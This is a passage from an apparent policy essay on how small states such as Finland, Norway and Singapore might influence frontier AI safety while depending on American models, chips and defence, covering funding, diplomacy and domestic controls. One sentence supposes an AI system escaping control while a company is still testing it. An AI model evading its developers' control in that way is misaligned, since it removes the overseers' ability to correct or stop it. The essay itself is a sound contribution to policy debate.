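If open models are close behind frontier models, losing access to American models does less harm, because a country can switch to an open one. But controlling frontier AI through a few companies also works less well, since dangerous abilities would soon appear in models that anyone can download. If the gap is large, such control is more feasible, but small states would be more dependent on American models.

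Brookings is also worried about dependence but more cautious about using leverage. It recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping some independent capacity in important parts of the AI supply chain and accepting dependence in others. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machines and materials that American chip firms need, but Brookings warns that using these to apply pressure would invite confrontation.

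It also predicts that Washington would react to a more modest effort by restricting chips, tightening cloud contracts, imposing tariffs or using security relationships. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains. The draft would bar members from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Nobody outside the department knows whether it sent the letter. Even so, an official in Singapore, which has joined Pax Silica, would have to consider whether a common market rule on safety might count as a duplicative initiative.

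### Reliance on American protection

The columnist Gideon Rachman thinks the weakness goes beyond AI. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to worsen that dependence.

Defence is the clearest example. Norway, Denmark and Finland belong to NATO and have bought American F-35 fighters, which need American software and spare parts. Switzerland and Singapore have ordered them too, so staying outside NATO does not avoid this dependence. In Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers*, Ian Bremmer argues that most middle powers need basic alignment with Washington on troops, weapons and intelligence, but have more freedom in trade and technical standards.

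His distinction helps only if Washington treats the subjects separately. It did not when it warned Sweden that joining the nuclear ban treaty could damage military cooperation. A Finnish government that had to choose between a strict AI test and a reliable supply of missiles would almost certainly choose the missiles.

### Replies to the dependence argument

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China, and that they should ask for continued access to frontier AI in return. This may work for South Korea or the Netherlands, which are essential suppliers to the chip industry. But a country that uses its influence to get access has less left to push for safety tests, and helping one side win could speed up the race.

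Another option is to build independent AI models. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* estimates that allied democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years. That is about a fifth of Norway's oil fund, so Norway may be the only small state that could, in theory, pay for it alone. It would still need American chips, which would leave it exposed to US export controls. Japan's planned industrial AI project faces the same risk because it will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

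The June episode also supports both sides. It was short, and it hurt American customers and a company preparing to go public, so Washington has reasons not to repeat it often. But Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice. Companies may learn to do so, and a future order could then cut off Norway with much less harm to the United States.

The most practical reply is that some of the proposals need little or no American permission. Finland can collect incident reports, set terms for public purchases and test open models even if the US government objects. Leicht would go further and give up on influencing AI development. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* summarises his view that this approach was always unlikely to work and is now harmful. He wants safety advocates in middle powers to work on making the use of AI go well in their own countries.

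He is probably right that a small state's first million dollars would achieve more there. But safe use in Finnish hospitals does nothing about a system that escapes control while a company in California is still testing it. A small state that followed his advice completely would be better prepared for some accidents but would have no influence on whether the worst one happens. Supporting the EU's enforcement and keeping a modest institute would preserve some chance of influence at low cost.

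### Cross-party support and stable funding

Any of this would take longer than most governments last. Norway's support for the campaign against nuclear weapons, for example, ended after the government changed in 2013. Finland faces a similar risk when it votes in April 2027. After the previous election, the parties took eleven weeks to form a government. If they take as long again, Finland will have only a caretaker cabinet during the Geneva AI summit in June. President Stubb will still be in office, but the government handles EU business and the budget.

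Nordic governments know how to bind their successors, at least politically. In 2024 every party in the Norwegian parliament agreed on a defence plan that runs to 2036. A similar agreement on AI could fix the institute's budget and the country's main demands for ten years. It would have to be fairly general, because nobody can predict what models will be able to do by then.

Stable funding matters more for an institute than a large first grant, since few specialists will leave a company for a job that might end after the next budget. Parliament could give the institute an endowment. At a return of 4 per cent, $750 million, or about 0.03 per cent of the oil fund, would provide $30 million a year. But an endowment would also make a badly run institute hard to close.

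### Technical diplomats and conduct at home

Diplomats will also need to understand what they negotiate. The seismologists in Geneva could design a monitoring system because Sweden and Norway let the same scientists work on it for 20 years, whereas foreign ministries usually move people every three or four years. Denmark appointed the first ambassador to the technology industry, Casper Klynge, in 2017 and gave him an office in Silicon Valley. He left for Microsoft in 2020. A small ministry should therefore train several of these specialists, and perhaps pay them more than other diplomats of the same rank.

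Finally, a government that asks others to accept controls should apply them to itself. Norway destroyed its landmines before it hosted the talks on banning them. To do the equivalent for AI, it would buy only systems that have passed independent tests, require data centres in Norway to report large training runs, and have the oil fund vote for the controls that the government requests abroad. Each step would mean losing some convenience, investment or American goodwill.

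Singapore has suggested a UN convention on AI safeguards. In November 2026 Tang reported that Megaspeed, a company based there, was suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Any agreement on frontier AI would probably depend on knowing where such chips are. If Singapore investigates the case thoroughly and publishes its findings, other governments will have more reason to trust it to help check an agreement.
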